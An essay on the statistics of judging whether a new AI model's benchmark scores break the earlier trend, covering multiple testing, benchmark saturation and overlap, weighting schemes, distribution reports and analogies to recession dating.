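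Economists use a related method to test whether a relationship has broken down at the end of a data series, where ordinary tests are weak. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a lecture on time series, explains a test that measures misfit in the last few observations and in every earlier window of the same length. The p-value is the share of windows that fit at least as badly. Hansen applied the test to forecasts of US GDP at eight horizons over the last three years of data. One of the eight p-values was 0.02, which is significant on its own. But a variant that weights the errors differently gave 0.29 for the same horizon, and Hansen concluded that the evidence did not suggest a break. The eight horizons are overlapping tests of one series, so a single low p-value among them is weak evidence.

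A walk-forward test is limited mainly by the number of past releases. With n past releases, the smallest p-value it can produce is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 5% takes at least 19. Testing twenty metrics separately at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.25% would take 399 past releases on every metric. Few trends in AI are anywhere near that long. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, quotes a statement by Anthropic that it fitted its capability trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 to eight models. A trend needs at least two earlier points, which leaves six past values for comparison. A new model that beats all six gets a p-value of 1/7, or 14%, the lowest Anthropic's next model could have reached. The test can still show that a supposed break is commonplace, and Anthropic ran one on its index to check whether every new model looks like a trend break at the time of its release.

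The history can also make a new jump look less unusual than it should. This happens when the history contains real jumps, or when its trends were estimated from only two or three early records, because such trends tend to miss by a wide margin. The history must include benchmarks that researchers have since abandoned, because an analyst at the time would have searched them too.

### Choices on a single metric

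An analyst who uses only one metric still has several choices to make, and trying different options until one gives a jump is also a search.

**Scale.** The invented benchmark that rose from 80% to 95% was 2.5 years ahead of its trend in percentage points, but 17.5 years ahead when the same three scores were converted to the reciprocal of the error rate.

Whether a jump appears can depend on the period used to fit the trend. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in land speed records when it fitted one straight line through all of them. When it split the records into several periods, each with its own straight line, it found four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The split is defensible because progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year at about the time jet-propelled cars arrived, but someone who wanted to find a jump could choose the split to produce one.

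Testing for an acceleration requires a breakpoint, the date when the old pace ends and the new one begins. When the date is unknown, Hansen calculates the test statistic at every date except those in the first and last 15% of the sample, and takes the largest value. This search requires a much higher threshold for significance. In Hansen's model of US GDP from 1960 to 2011, the largest statistic was 27. The 1% threshold is about 18.5 for a date fixed in advance but 26.7 after the search, so the result only just passes, with a p-value of 0.008. That p-value relies on an approximation for long series, and Hansen's series had about two hundred quarters. When he instead simulated data with no break, the p-value rose to 0.106. He warns that in small samples the test finds breaks far too often.

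Trends in AI are much shorter, and the interesting breakpoint is usually at the end. Anthropic tried three breakpoints when it estimated how much faster its own index had risen up to Mythos Preview, and *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the details for two of them. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points, a factor of 4.28. The steeper trend includes only two models, announced two months apart, so an error of one point in either score would change the yearly rate by about six points. Anthropic published the whole range, which is better than picking one breakpoint because readers can see how much the estimate depends on that choice.

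**Checkpoint and settings.** Evaluators sometimes test an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), as Anthropic's external partners did with Mythos Preview. Many models also have settings for how long they reason before answering. Anthropic uses each model's best-scoring configuration, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but the best of several noisy scores is on average too high. If four configurations are equally good, the best measured score is about one standard deviation of the noise above the true value, and with ten configurations it is about one and a half. Using the same rule for every model removes this bias from the trend only if each model had a similar number of configurations, so a new model tested in ten configurations has an advantage over an old one tested in two.

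**Baseline.** Developers often compare a release with their own previous model instead of the field's record, which can make the jump look much larger. Suppose the best score in the field is 75, the developer's last model scored 60, and the record has been rising by ten points a year. A new model that scores 80 is half a year of progress ahead of the field's record but two years ahead of the developer's last model. Developers also commonly compare a release only with competitors' models. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview beat the best competitor listed by Anthropic on 17 of 18 benchmarks, with a median lead of 13.1 points on those 17. These figures measure leads over competitors, not jumps over the previous record. If an earlier Anthropic model already held the record on some of these benchmarks, part of the lead existed before the release. Without dates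 and rates of progress, we also cannot convert 13.1 points into years.

Four scales, three trend windows, two checkpoints and two baselines give 48 ways to calculate one jump on one metric. The 48 results are closely related, so the chance of a false positive is much lower than for 48 independent tests, but the largest is still likely to be well above the typical one. An index also requires choosing which benchmarks to include, which Anthropic called the greatest uncertainty in its own index.

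### Naming the metrics in advance

The most direct protection is to decide all of this before the release. Announcing an interest in "coding ability" would not be enough, because it leaves most of the choices open. A usable commitment might be "The next model breaks the trend if METR puts its 50% time horizon more than six months ahead of a line fitted to the logarithm of all records since 2024." The walk-forward values can help set the number of months, because they show how often past releases would have crossed each threshold.

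Naming a few metrics, rather than twenty to be safe, also makes real jumps easier to detect. With three tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, compared with 64% for twenty, and the Bonferroni threshold for each test is 1.7% instead of 0.25%. Benjamini and Hochberg found in simulations that every method they tried became less able to detect real effects as the number of tests grew.

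However, a list of metrics named in advance can miss a capability that nobody foresaw, or one that had no good metric yet. Cybersecurity tests of Mythos Preview are an example. Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking challenges, would have been a sensible metric to name a year or two earlier. Anthropic ran 35 of its challenges, the model solved all of them in every attempt, and the company now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative. A perfect score sets a lower limit on how far a model has advanced. The larger change appeared when models had to write working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably. A list from 2025 could not have included that evaluation, because Anthropic built it from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found.

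Analysts should not ignore a jump on a metric they did not name beforehand, but it should count for less than a jump on one they did, because they found it by searching. Drug developers have a similar problem when they screen many chemicals for possible effects. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend accepting a controlled share of false leads at the screening stage, then testing those leads again in a separate confirmatory study. For a language model, the confirmation could be a fresh set of tasks written by somebody else, with the scale, baseline and threshold fixed before anyone runs them. This is one test instead of dozens, so it needs no large correction. Passing it can show that the jump was not spurious, but the model may still have jumped only on a narrow skill.

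Some decisions can't wait for confirmation that a model broke the trend, but many of these depend on what the model can do, not on how early it arrived. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which would have been just as dangerous if it had been exactly on trend.

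## Which benchmarks belong in the count

An analyst can count how many benchmarks show a jump instead of relying on one score, but the result depends on which benchmarks are included. Suppose five of twenty jumped. If ten of the other fifteen could not have shown a jump however capable the model was, the fair count is five of ten. If the five that jumped are near-copies of one another, they amount to little more than one result.

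### History and room to improve

A trend needs at least two earlier points, so the third record on a benchmark is the first that can be a jump. AI Impacts also ruled out points if earlier records were probably missing or the value was too ambiguous, but still used those points to establish the trend for later ones.

Many benchmarks have few past scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, and only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. The paper then merged variants of the same benchmark and kept only benchmarks with scores for at least 8 models and models with at least 15 scores. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23.3% of the pairs. So some of the benchmarks that developers report with a major release probably have too few earlier scores to show a trend.

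The earlier scores must also come from the same test conditions as the new one. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, changing the software that runs a model through a benchmark can shift its score by more than five points, and repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by one to three. If the best score rises by five points a year, a change of testing software alone can look like a year of progress.

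A benchmark without a long history of record scores can sometimes still be counted. AI Impacts had no long series for the world's largest ships, but it had one for the Royal Navy's. The world's largest ship is never smaller than the Navy's largest, and a Navy ship had recently been the largest in the world. The world record therefore started at least as high as the Navy's and reached the same size, so it cannot have grown faster. The Great Eastern was far ahead of the Navy's trend, so it must also have been ahead of the world's. The same reasoning works for a benchmark on which only one developer has a long series of scores, as long as that developer held the overall record at the end of the series.

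A benchmark also needs room for a jump. On a percentage scale, the largest value any release can reach is

largest possible value = (100 − record) ÷ yearly rate − years since the record

For a record of 80% that rises by five points a year, the four-year limit therefore shrinks to three years if the record is already a year old.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how fast scores rose on five well-known benchmarks. The slowest was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at 9 percentage points a year, and the fastest was MATH, a set of mathematics problems, at 34. At that rate, MATH scores would go from 0% to 100% in less than three years, so no model could be ten years ahead of the trend on MATH, measured in percentage points. A ten-year lead is also impossible on MMLU, because guessing among four options already scores 25% and the other 75 points equal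 about eight years of progress.

Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. Krakauer's best-fitting curve for MMLU levels off at 94%. If that is right, a record score of 90% leaves four points to gain, or about five months of progress. The estimate comes from only seven record scores, so the true limit could be a few points higher or lower.

Log-odds don't fully solve the ceiling problem, because a perfect score has an infinite value. The usual solution is to replace 100% with a number slightly below it, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did. In the invented benchmark whose record rose from 70% to 80% in two years, treating a perfect score as 99.5% makes it equal to 14.5 years of progress, and treating it as 99.9% makes it equal to 20.5. Because the result depends on the number the analyst chooses, a perfect score should count as "at least" some value.

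An analyst can calculate the largest jump each benchmark could show and drop those that cannot reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is six months of progress. A benchmark with a record of 96% and a rate of ten points a year has room for less than five months, so it should not count as evidence that the model failed to jump. This check must use only records from before the release. If a new model raises the record from 70% to 99%, the benchmark looks saturated afterwards, and dropping it would remove one of the benchmarks most likely to show a jump.

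### Benchmarks near zero and near the maximum

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark can hide large differences between models that all score near the bottom or near the top. GPT-2 and the much weaker first GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

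Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, which distorts the count even before a benchmark reaches either end. Suppose that a new model appears every year and that progress is perfectly steady, with log-odds rising by exactly one a year. The last column takes the gain between the two previous records as the earlier rate:

| Year | Record | Years early in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
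| 1 | 0.7% | no trend yet |
| 2 | 1.8% | no trend yet |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 26.9% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 50.0% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 73.1% | 0 |
| 8 | 88.1% | −0.4 |
| 9 | 95.3% | −0.5 |

Every model in this example arrived on schedule, yet with a threshold of six months, the first four models with an earlier trend to compare against count as jumps and the last three don't. So when scores are in percentage points, a count that mixes young and old benchmarks partly measures how old the benchmarks are. In log-odds, every deviation from the trend would be zero, but single answers then have a large effect near zero as well as near the maximum. On a test of 100 questions, getting two right instead of one would equal 0.7 years of progress at the example's rate. The most reliable benchmarks are therefore those where the best score before the release was somewhere in the middle of the scale.

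Epoch AI plots the score it expects on each benchmark for each value of its capabilities index. If the curve is steep, a small gain in general capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark will probably saturate quickly. A benchmark with a shallow curve separates models over a wider range of capability, so it will probably stay useful for longer. A composite index can link saturated benchmarks to newer ones, but a simple count cannot.

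### Benchmarks chosen because models fail them

When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with one that current models do badly on. *General capability*, an essay on scales for measuring AI progress, calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the choice of tests depends on what the models can already do. Epoch AI likewise suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models score poorly on them.

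If researchers regularly refresh a set of benchmarks in this way, it will always contain many with record scores near zero. As the table above shows, steady progress on such benchmarks looks fast in percentage points. Almost every release will therefore seem to jump on some of the new tests, while the old tests, where it could not have jumped, are dropped from the set.

Discarding questions that current models can answer creates another artificial gain. Suppose the best model faces 1,000 candidate questions. It always answers 300 correctly, always misses 300, and has an even chance on the other 400. In one run it misses about 500, and the benchmark's makers publish only those. Its official score is 0%, but about 200 of the published questions are ones it has an even chance of answering, so on a second try it would get about 100 right and score about 20%. An equally good new model would also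 score about 20%, raising the record by 20 points without any progress.

Running older models on a new benchmark, under the same conditions and after its makers have finalized the questions, gives it a history on its first day. If the older models all score near zero, the benchmark still isn't eligible for the count until newer models have established a trend.

### How strongly benchmarks overlap

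The eligible benchmarks may still measure much the same thing. Researchers usually study this overlap with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Factor analysis, a related method, models the correlations between scores as the result of a few hidden abilities.

An early factor analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three substantial factors and no single dominant one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) then studied many more models and found that all its tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. Human scores on different cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

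Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Models scored high on the second component, which was borderline significant, if they were good at working through computer tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness".

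Other studies found more overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten standard benchmarks, and Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed the six benchmarks on a popular leaderboard for open models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analysed only cybersecurity tasks.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
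| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from 2023 or later | about 50% by one component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
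| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78–90% by one component, 91–98% by two |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% by one component |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 tasks | 95% by one component |

Epoch AI's figure may be lower than the other recent ones because its data include tests of vision and computer use, which differ more from one another than the usual question sets do.

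These figures probably overstate the overlap that matters for counting jumps, which is whether a model ahead of trend on one benchmark is also ahead on others. Raw scores correlate partly because newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and warns that a benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with any other that covers a similar period. Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a line through each benchmark's scores over time and correlating the deviations from the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. This is the most relevant estimate, although it comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

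Model size may also explain some of the remaining overlap. Kearns (2026) concluded in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor on one leaderboard appears to be a proxy for size. The correlation between benchmarks can also depend heavily on which models are included. Sha and Zhao report that scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 better-known ones.

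Other evidence also suggests that overlap is weaker among the best models. Krakauer found an average correlation of only 0.43 among the newest models, though the sample included only four. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual performance, found that a model's typical deviation on a particular reasoning benchmark was about 12 points, twice the typical difference in overall strength between a model and the average. On language-understanding benchmarks, overall strength dominated. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore a reasonable working value for a mixed set of benchmarks, but an analyst should check whether the conclusion still holds at 0.3.

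### The effective number of benchmarks

If m scores have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their mean is (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ m times the variance of a single score. For independent scores it would be 1 ÷ m times. The m correlated scores are therefore worth as much, for averaging, as this many independent ones:

effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twenty benchmarks with a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.6 count as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent benchmarks. Adding twenty more of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 1.67 here.

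If all the correlations are equal, the effective number is also one divided by the first component's share of the variance. A component that explains half the variance corresponds to about two independent benchmarks, and one that explains 75% corresponds to about 1.3. Real correlations are unequal, so this conversion is only rough.

The effective number for averaging does not give the chance of a false jump. Putting 1.6 into the formula for independent metrics gives an 8% chance of at least one false jump at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is far too low. The chance depends on the most extreme of the twenty scores, and correlation reduces the spread of extremes much less than it reduces the information in the average. If deviations from trend follow a bell curve and all correlations are equal, twenty benchmarks give these results:

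| Correlation | Effective number for averaging | Chance of at least one false jump | Independent benchmarks with the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 64% | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 45% | 11.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 29% | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 19% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |

Correlation between benchmarks makes a count less safe, even though it makes the one-metric rule safer (its 29% error rate is still high). Twenty benchmarks produce one false jump on average at any correlation, but when the benchmarks are correlated, false jumps tend to occur together. The chance of five or more is about 0.3% if the benchmarks are independent and about 7% at a correlation of 0.6. Five jumps out of twenty would therefore be strong evidence from independent benchmarks, but from benchmarks that overlap this much they could be one broad fluctuation.

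### Weighting the votes

The simplest count treats every benchmark equally, which favors whichever skill has the most benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) makes the same point about aggregate scores, where redundant benchmarks give disproportionate weight to the capabilities they repeatedly measure. On the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao studied, the rankings on two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so an equal-weight average effectively counts one result twice. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the overall ranking, but the leading model fell to fourth.

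Giving each domain one vote, split among its benchmarks, limits this double counting. Importance weights instead reflect what a particular user needs. Suppose that twenty eligible benchmarks comprise ten on coding, four on mathematics, three on science, two on vision and one on cybersecurity. Release A jumps on five coding benchmarks. Release B jumps on two science benchmarks, both vision benchmarks and the cybersecurity one. Each has jumped on five of twenty, but the weighted share that jumped can be very different:

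| Weighting | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% |
| One vote per domain | 10% | 53% |
| Software company: coding 70%, others 7.5% each | 35% | 20% |
| Security agency: cybersecurity 50%, coding 20%, others 10% each | 10% | 67% |

Giving each domain one vote requires a list of domains, and subject labels are a poor guide. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of a benchmark for calling software functions formed only seven groups, and that scores on MMLU-Pro's 14 academic subjects had an average correlation of 0.95. They also found at least eight statistically significant dimensions in BigCodeBench, which has a single label, although only two or three were reliably reproducible. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* instead groups benchmarks by how models score on them, using data from Epoch AI. This method needs enough models with scores on the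 same benchmarks, and the groups may change when new models arrive.

Domain votes aren't independent either. In Epoch AI's summary, the median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, although its method notes swap the two values. At a correlation of 0.68, five domain votes carry only about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

Only a count weighted by importance answers a practical question, such as whether a model changes what an attacker can do. But such a count can rest on very little data. In the security agency's count, a single faulty cybersecurity benchmark can move the result by 50 percentage points. The agency would do better to spread that weight over several different tests of the same ability. It should also divide the weight among groups of near-copies rather than among individual benchmarks, because otherwise adding a duplicate gives a skill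 more weight without anyone deciding that it should.

Whoever chooses the weights should do so before the release, because the 25% in the example could become 10% or 67% without any change in the scores. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights on their leaderboard, and the top model changed in 38% of them, or 19% when they kept the weights closer to equal. The choice of benchmarks mattered even more. The best set of four had a rank agreement of 0.94 with the full ranking, where 1 is identical, while the worst reached only 0.76. These results concern rankings of models, but a count of jumps can be manipulated in the same way, and readers are less likely to notice that a few inconvenient benchmarks are missing than that the weights are odd.

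## Reporting the spread of results across all metrics

The share of benchmarks that show a jump summarizes a release in one percentage. If the analyst also publishes the result for every benchmark, readers who would weight the benchmarks differently can recalculate the percentage.

### What a distribution report contains

A full distribution report has four parts:

1. The list of eligible metrics, which the analyst fixes before the release, with a reason for each omission that might surprise a reader.
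2. The years-of-progress value for each metric, along with the scale, the previous record and the period that went into the calculation.
3. The median, the quartiles and the maximum. A quarter of the values lie below the lower quartile and a quarter lie above the upper one.
4. The share of metrics above a stated threshold.

This format still works with perfect scores, for which we know only a minimum number of years. If a perfect score is worth at least five years and the median is one year, its exact value doesn't affect the median, but we would need that value to calculate a mean. The share above a threshold may become a range. If, out of twenty metrics, one is twelve years early and two are at least five years early, the share above ten years is between 5% and 15%.

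Nobody appears to have published the spread of a language model's years-of-progress values across all metrics. The closest proposal comes from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, often by playing video games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, noted that most papers summarised scores from dozens of Atari games with a mean or a median. On one set of 55 games, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human average on a single game, James Bond, and such outliers inflated their means. The median is too insensitive to low scores, since an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. Agarwal and colleagues recommended showing the whole distribution and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

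METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared rates of progress on nine existing benchmarks to check whether the trend on METR's own software tasks was an outlier. Time horizons for coding, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months, and the horizon on METR's tasks was doubling about every four months, in the middle of that range. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling much more slowly, about every 20 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate.

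The METR comparison covers long-run rates, so it cannot show whether any one release jumped. The estimates are also noisy. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, and it had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks. The choice of benchmarks may be a bigger problem. METR thought it plausible that people build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress within months. If so, the spread leaves out areas where progress is slow. Any report on the spread of language model results would then have the same bias unless its author looked for tests on which models improve slowly.

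### Two releases with the same average

Suppose two releases have results on the same twenty eligible metrics. Release A is 0 years early on eight metrics, 0.5 years early on six, 1 year early on three, and 3, 6 and 12 years early on the last three. Release B is 1.35 years early on all twenty.

| Summary | Release A | Release B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.35 | 1.35 | neither |
| Lower quartile | 0 | 1.35 | B |
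| Median | 0.5 | 1.35 | B |
| Upper quartile | 1 | 1.35 | B |
| Interquartile mean | 0.4 | 1.35 | B |
| Maximum | 12 | 1.35 | A |
| Share above ten years | 5% | 0% | A |
| Share above one year | 15% | 100% | B |

Only release A counts as discontinuous under the one-metric rule with a ten-year threshold, while only release B does under a rule that requires most metrics to be more than a year early. The mean doesn't distinguish the two releases, so reporting it alone would hide how different they are.

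The verdict on A depends on one benchmark, whose twelve-year jump accounts for 12 of the 27 years in A's total. Without it, the mean of the other nineteen metrics is about 0.8 years. If that benchmark is faulty, the one-metric rule no longer counts A as discontinuous. No single faulty benchmark could change the verdict on B, but something that raised every score slightly, such as more generous test settings than earlier models had, would also produce B's pattern.

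Someone who wants to know whether models improved in general should look at the median, which favours B. Someone responsible for a particular risk should first check which metric was twelve years early, and none of the summaries in the table shows that. A report therefore also needs the full list of metrics.

### Choosing a threshold

A ten-year threshold is arbitrary, and so is any other. Instead of defending one number, we can calculate the share of metrics above every possible threshold. This gives a curve called a performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues adapted from the testing of optimisation software. Here are some points on the two curves:

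| Share of metrics more than this many years early | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 60% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Release B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

B has the higher share at every threshold below 1.35 years, and A has the higher share from 1.35 to 12 years. If one release had the higher curve everywhere, the choice of threshold could not change the ranking. Agarwal and colleagues found that one curve is rarely higher everywhere when there are many tasks. On the Atari games, for example, the algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of at least twice the human score but worse at lower ones. When the curves cross, an analyst who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make either release look better.

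The result can also depend on whether scores equal to the threshold count. Agarwal and colleagues count only scores above it, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also counts scores equal to it. At a threshold of one year, release A has 15% of its metrics above the threshold but 30% at or above it, because three metrics are exactly one year early.

Agarwal and colleagues also draw an uncertainty band around the curve by repeatedly resampling the runs on each task. Evaluators who run a language model several times on each benchmark could do the same, but the band would reflect only the noise in the new score. The earlier yearly rate often comes from a handful of records, so an analyst should also recalculate the values with individual records left out.

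### Testing how many metrics moved

A profile shows how many metrics came early, but some of those may be flukes. Benjamini and Heller (2008) developed a test for the claim that at least *k* of *m* metrics truly moved. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to language-processing research, where researchers often compare two algorithms on many datasets and count the significant differences.

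The null hypothesis is that fewer than *k* of the metrics moved. We calculate a p-value for each metric, sort them from smallest to largest, and take

p-value for "at least k moved" = (m − k + 1) × (k-th smallest p-value)

The multiplier *m* − *k* + 1 is the number of metrics that did not move if exactly *k* − 1 did, which is the hardest case to tell apart from *k*. In that case, if the *k*-th smallest p-value is below some level *t*, at least one unmoved metric must have a p-value below *t*, because only *k* − 1 metrics moved. Each unmoved metric has a p-value below *t* with probability at most *t*, so the chance that any of them does is at most (*m* − *k* + 1) × *t*, whether or not the metrics are independent.

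For *k* = 1, the formula is the Bonferroni correction applied to the smallest p-value, which is the right test for the one-metric rule. For *k* = *m*, the multiplier is one, so the claim that every metric moved requires only that the largest p-value be below 5%. In *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021), *k* is "set by the analyst", which may look as arbitrary as choosing a threshold. Dror and colleagues avoid the choice by trying *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and reporting the last value before the test fails. The chance that this number is too high is at most 5%.

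One of their examples compares two programs that classify product reviews as positive or negative. Each program learns from reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and classifies reviews of another, such as DVDs. Four kinds of product give twelve pairings, and each test set appears in three of them, so the results overlap much as benchmark results do.

| k | k-th smallest p-value | Multiplier | p-value for "at least k" |
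|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000019 | 12 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 11 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 10 | 0.0110 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 9 | 0.0110 (9 × 0.0011 = 0.0099) |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 8 | 0.0112 |
| 6 | 0.0038 | 7 | 0.0266 |
| 7 | 0.0119 | 6 | 0.0714 |

At *k* = 4 the product is smaller than at *k* = 3. Evidence for at least four cannot be stronger than evidence for at least three, so the method uses the larger value for *k* = 4 as well. The new program was significantly better in ten of the twelve pairings when each was tested alone, but the procedure supports only the claim that it was better in at least six. Holm's method also finds six pairings, and it identifies which six.

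Another version of the test combines the larger p-values using Ronald Fisher's method. It can detect more differences, but it assumes the datasets are independent. In a comparison of two programs that analyse sentence structure in seven kinds of text, two p-values were below 5%. The simple version above supported a difference on at least one kind of text, and Fisher's version on at least five. Several p-values between 8% and 10% are unconvincing individually but are unlikely to occur together by chance if the datasets are independent, which language model benchmarks are not. Dror and colleagues simulated a hundred datasets with no real differences, two-thirds of them in two correlated groups. Fisher's version wrongly found a difference 23% of the time, compared with 5% for the simple version and 94% for plain counting.

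Whether the test ranks release A or release B higher depends on how much past records deviated from their trends. If the deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 years on every metric, the test finds that at least three metrics moved for A and all twenty moved for B. If the standard deviation is a whole year, it still finds at least three for A but none for B. None of B's values is then extreme enough to survive the correction, and this version of the test doesn't take into account that all twenty came early. The average does, although overlap between benchmarks makes it weaker evidence. With a correlation of 0.6, an on-trend release would average 1.35 years early or more about 4% of the time, while with independent benchmarks this would practically never happen.

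Language models also have too short a history for this test. With p-values from a walk-forward test, showing that at least ten of twenty metrics moved would take 219 past releases on each metric. Applying the walk-forward test to the median across metrics is more practical. This compares the new release's median with the median at each past release, using the metrics that were eligible at the time. It can show whether the typical value was unusual, but not how many metrics moved.

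Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because they give only a yes or no, and with enough data even a trivial difference will be significant. That is a good reason to report the size of each jump alongside the test result, but we still need to know how many of the jumps are probably real. Dror and colleagues say their method is useful mostly when the datasets are genuinely different.

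### Breadth and depth in economics

To judge whether an economy is growing or shrinking, economists have to summarise dozens of series that disagree. One of their tools is the diffusion index, which shows the direction and breadth of change (Pinto, *Understanding Diffusion Indexes*, 2025). The Conference Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* gives the method for ten series that tend to turn before the US economy does. A series scores 1 if it rose by more than 0.05%, 0 if it fell by more than 0.05%, and 0.5 otherwise. In July 1997 seven of the ten series improved, two worsened and one was unchanged, so the index was 7.5 ÷ 10 × 100 = 75.

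We could score a language model in the same way, giving it 1 for each metric on which it is more than three months early, 0 for each on which it is more than three months late, and 0.5 for the rest. Release A would score 80 and release B 100. One objection is that the index ignores how early or late a release is. B would still score 100 if it were 13.5 years early on every metric instead of 1.35.

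This objection is weaker in some fields than in others. According to Pinto and Waddell's *Why Use a Diffusion Index?*, a diffusion index measures change well when the share of units that change explains more of the total movement than the size of their changes does. Employment seems to meet this condition, since the Richmond Fed, a regional central bank that publishes such indexes from its business surveys, reports that movements in employment mostly reflect how many firms report a change. Release A would fail the condition badly, because three of its metrics account for 21 of its 27 years. Analysts could check past language model releases for the same pattern. If the average value was high mainly when many benchmarks came early, a count would be a reasonable summary.

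Another solution is to require both breadth and depth. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index September 2025* (2025) describes a rule that signals a recession only if the six-month diffusion index is at or below 50 and the composite of the same series is shrinking at an annual rate of more than 4.3%. A similar rule for language models might require more than half of the metrics to come early and the mean to exceed one year. Release A would pass, with 12 of its 20 metrics early and a mean of 1.35 years, even though two metrics account for most of that mean. The rule should therefore measure depth with the median, which is only half a year for A.

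The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, has a committee that dates American recessions without a formula or a fixed rule for choosing and weighting data series. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee considers a decline's depth, its diffusion across the economy and its duration. Each must be present to some degree, but an extreme value on one can partly make up for a weak value on another. The downturn that began in February 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee called it a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

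The press often defines a recession more simply, as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* rejects this definition for several reasons, including that it relies on GDP alone and ignores how far GDP fell. The 2001 recession did not include two such quarters in a row. A fixed threshold on a single benchmark has similar weaknesses.

By the criteria NBER uses for recessions, release A's jump is deep but limited to a few metrics, while release B's is widespread but shallow. We can't judge the duration of either jump on release day, because we don't yet know whether later models will keep the advantage. NBER's committee has taken between 4 and 21 months to announce a turning point, because it waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions. It can wait that long because its job is to keep a historical record. A company deciding whether to release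 a model can't, so it has to rely on the size of the gains and how widely they spread across metrics.

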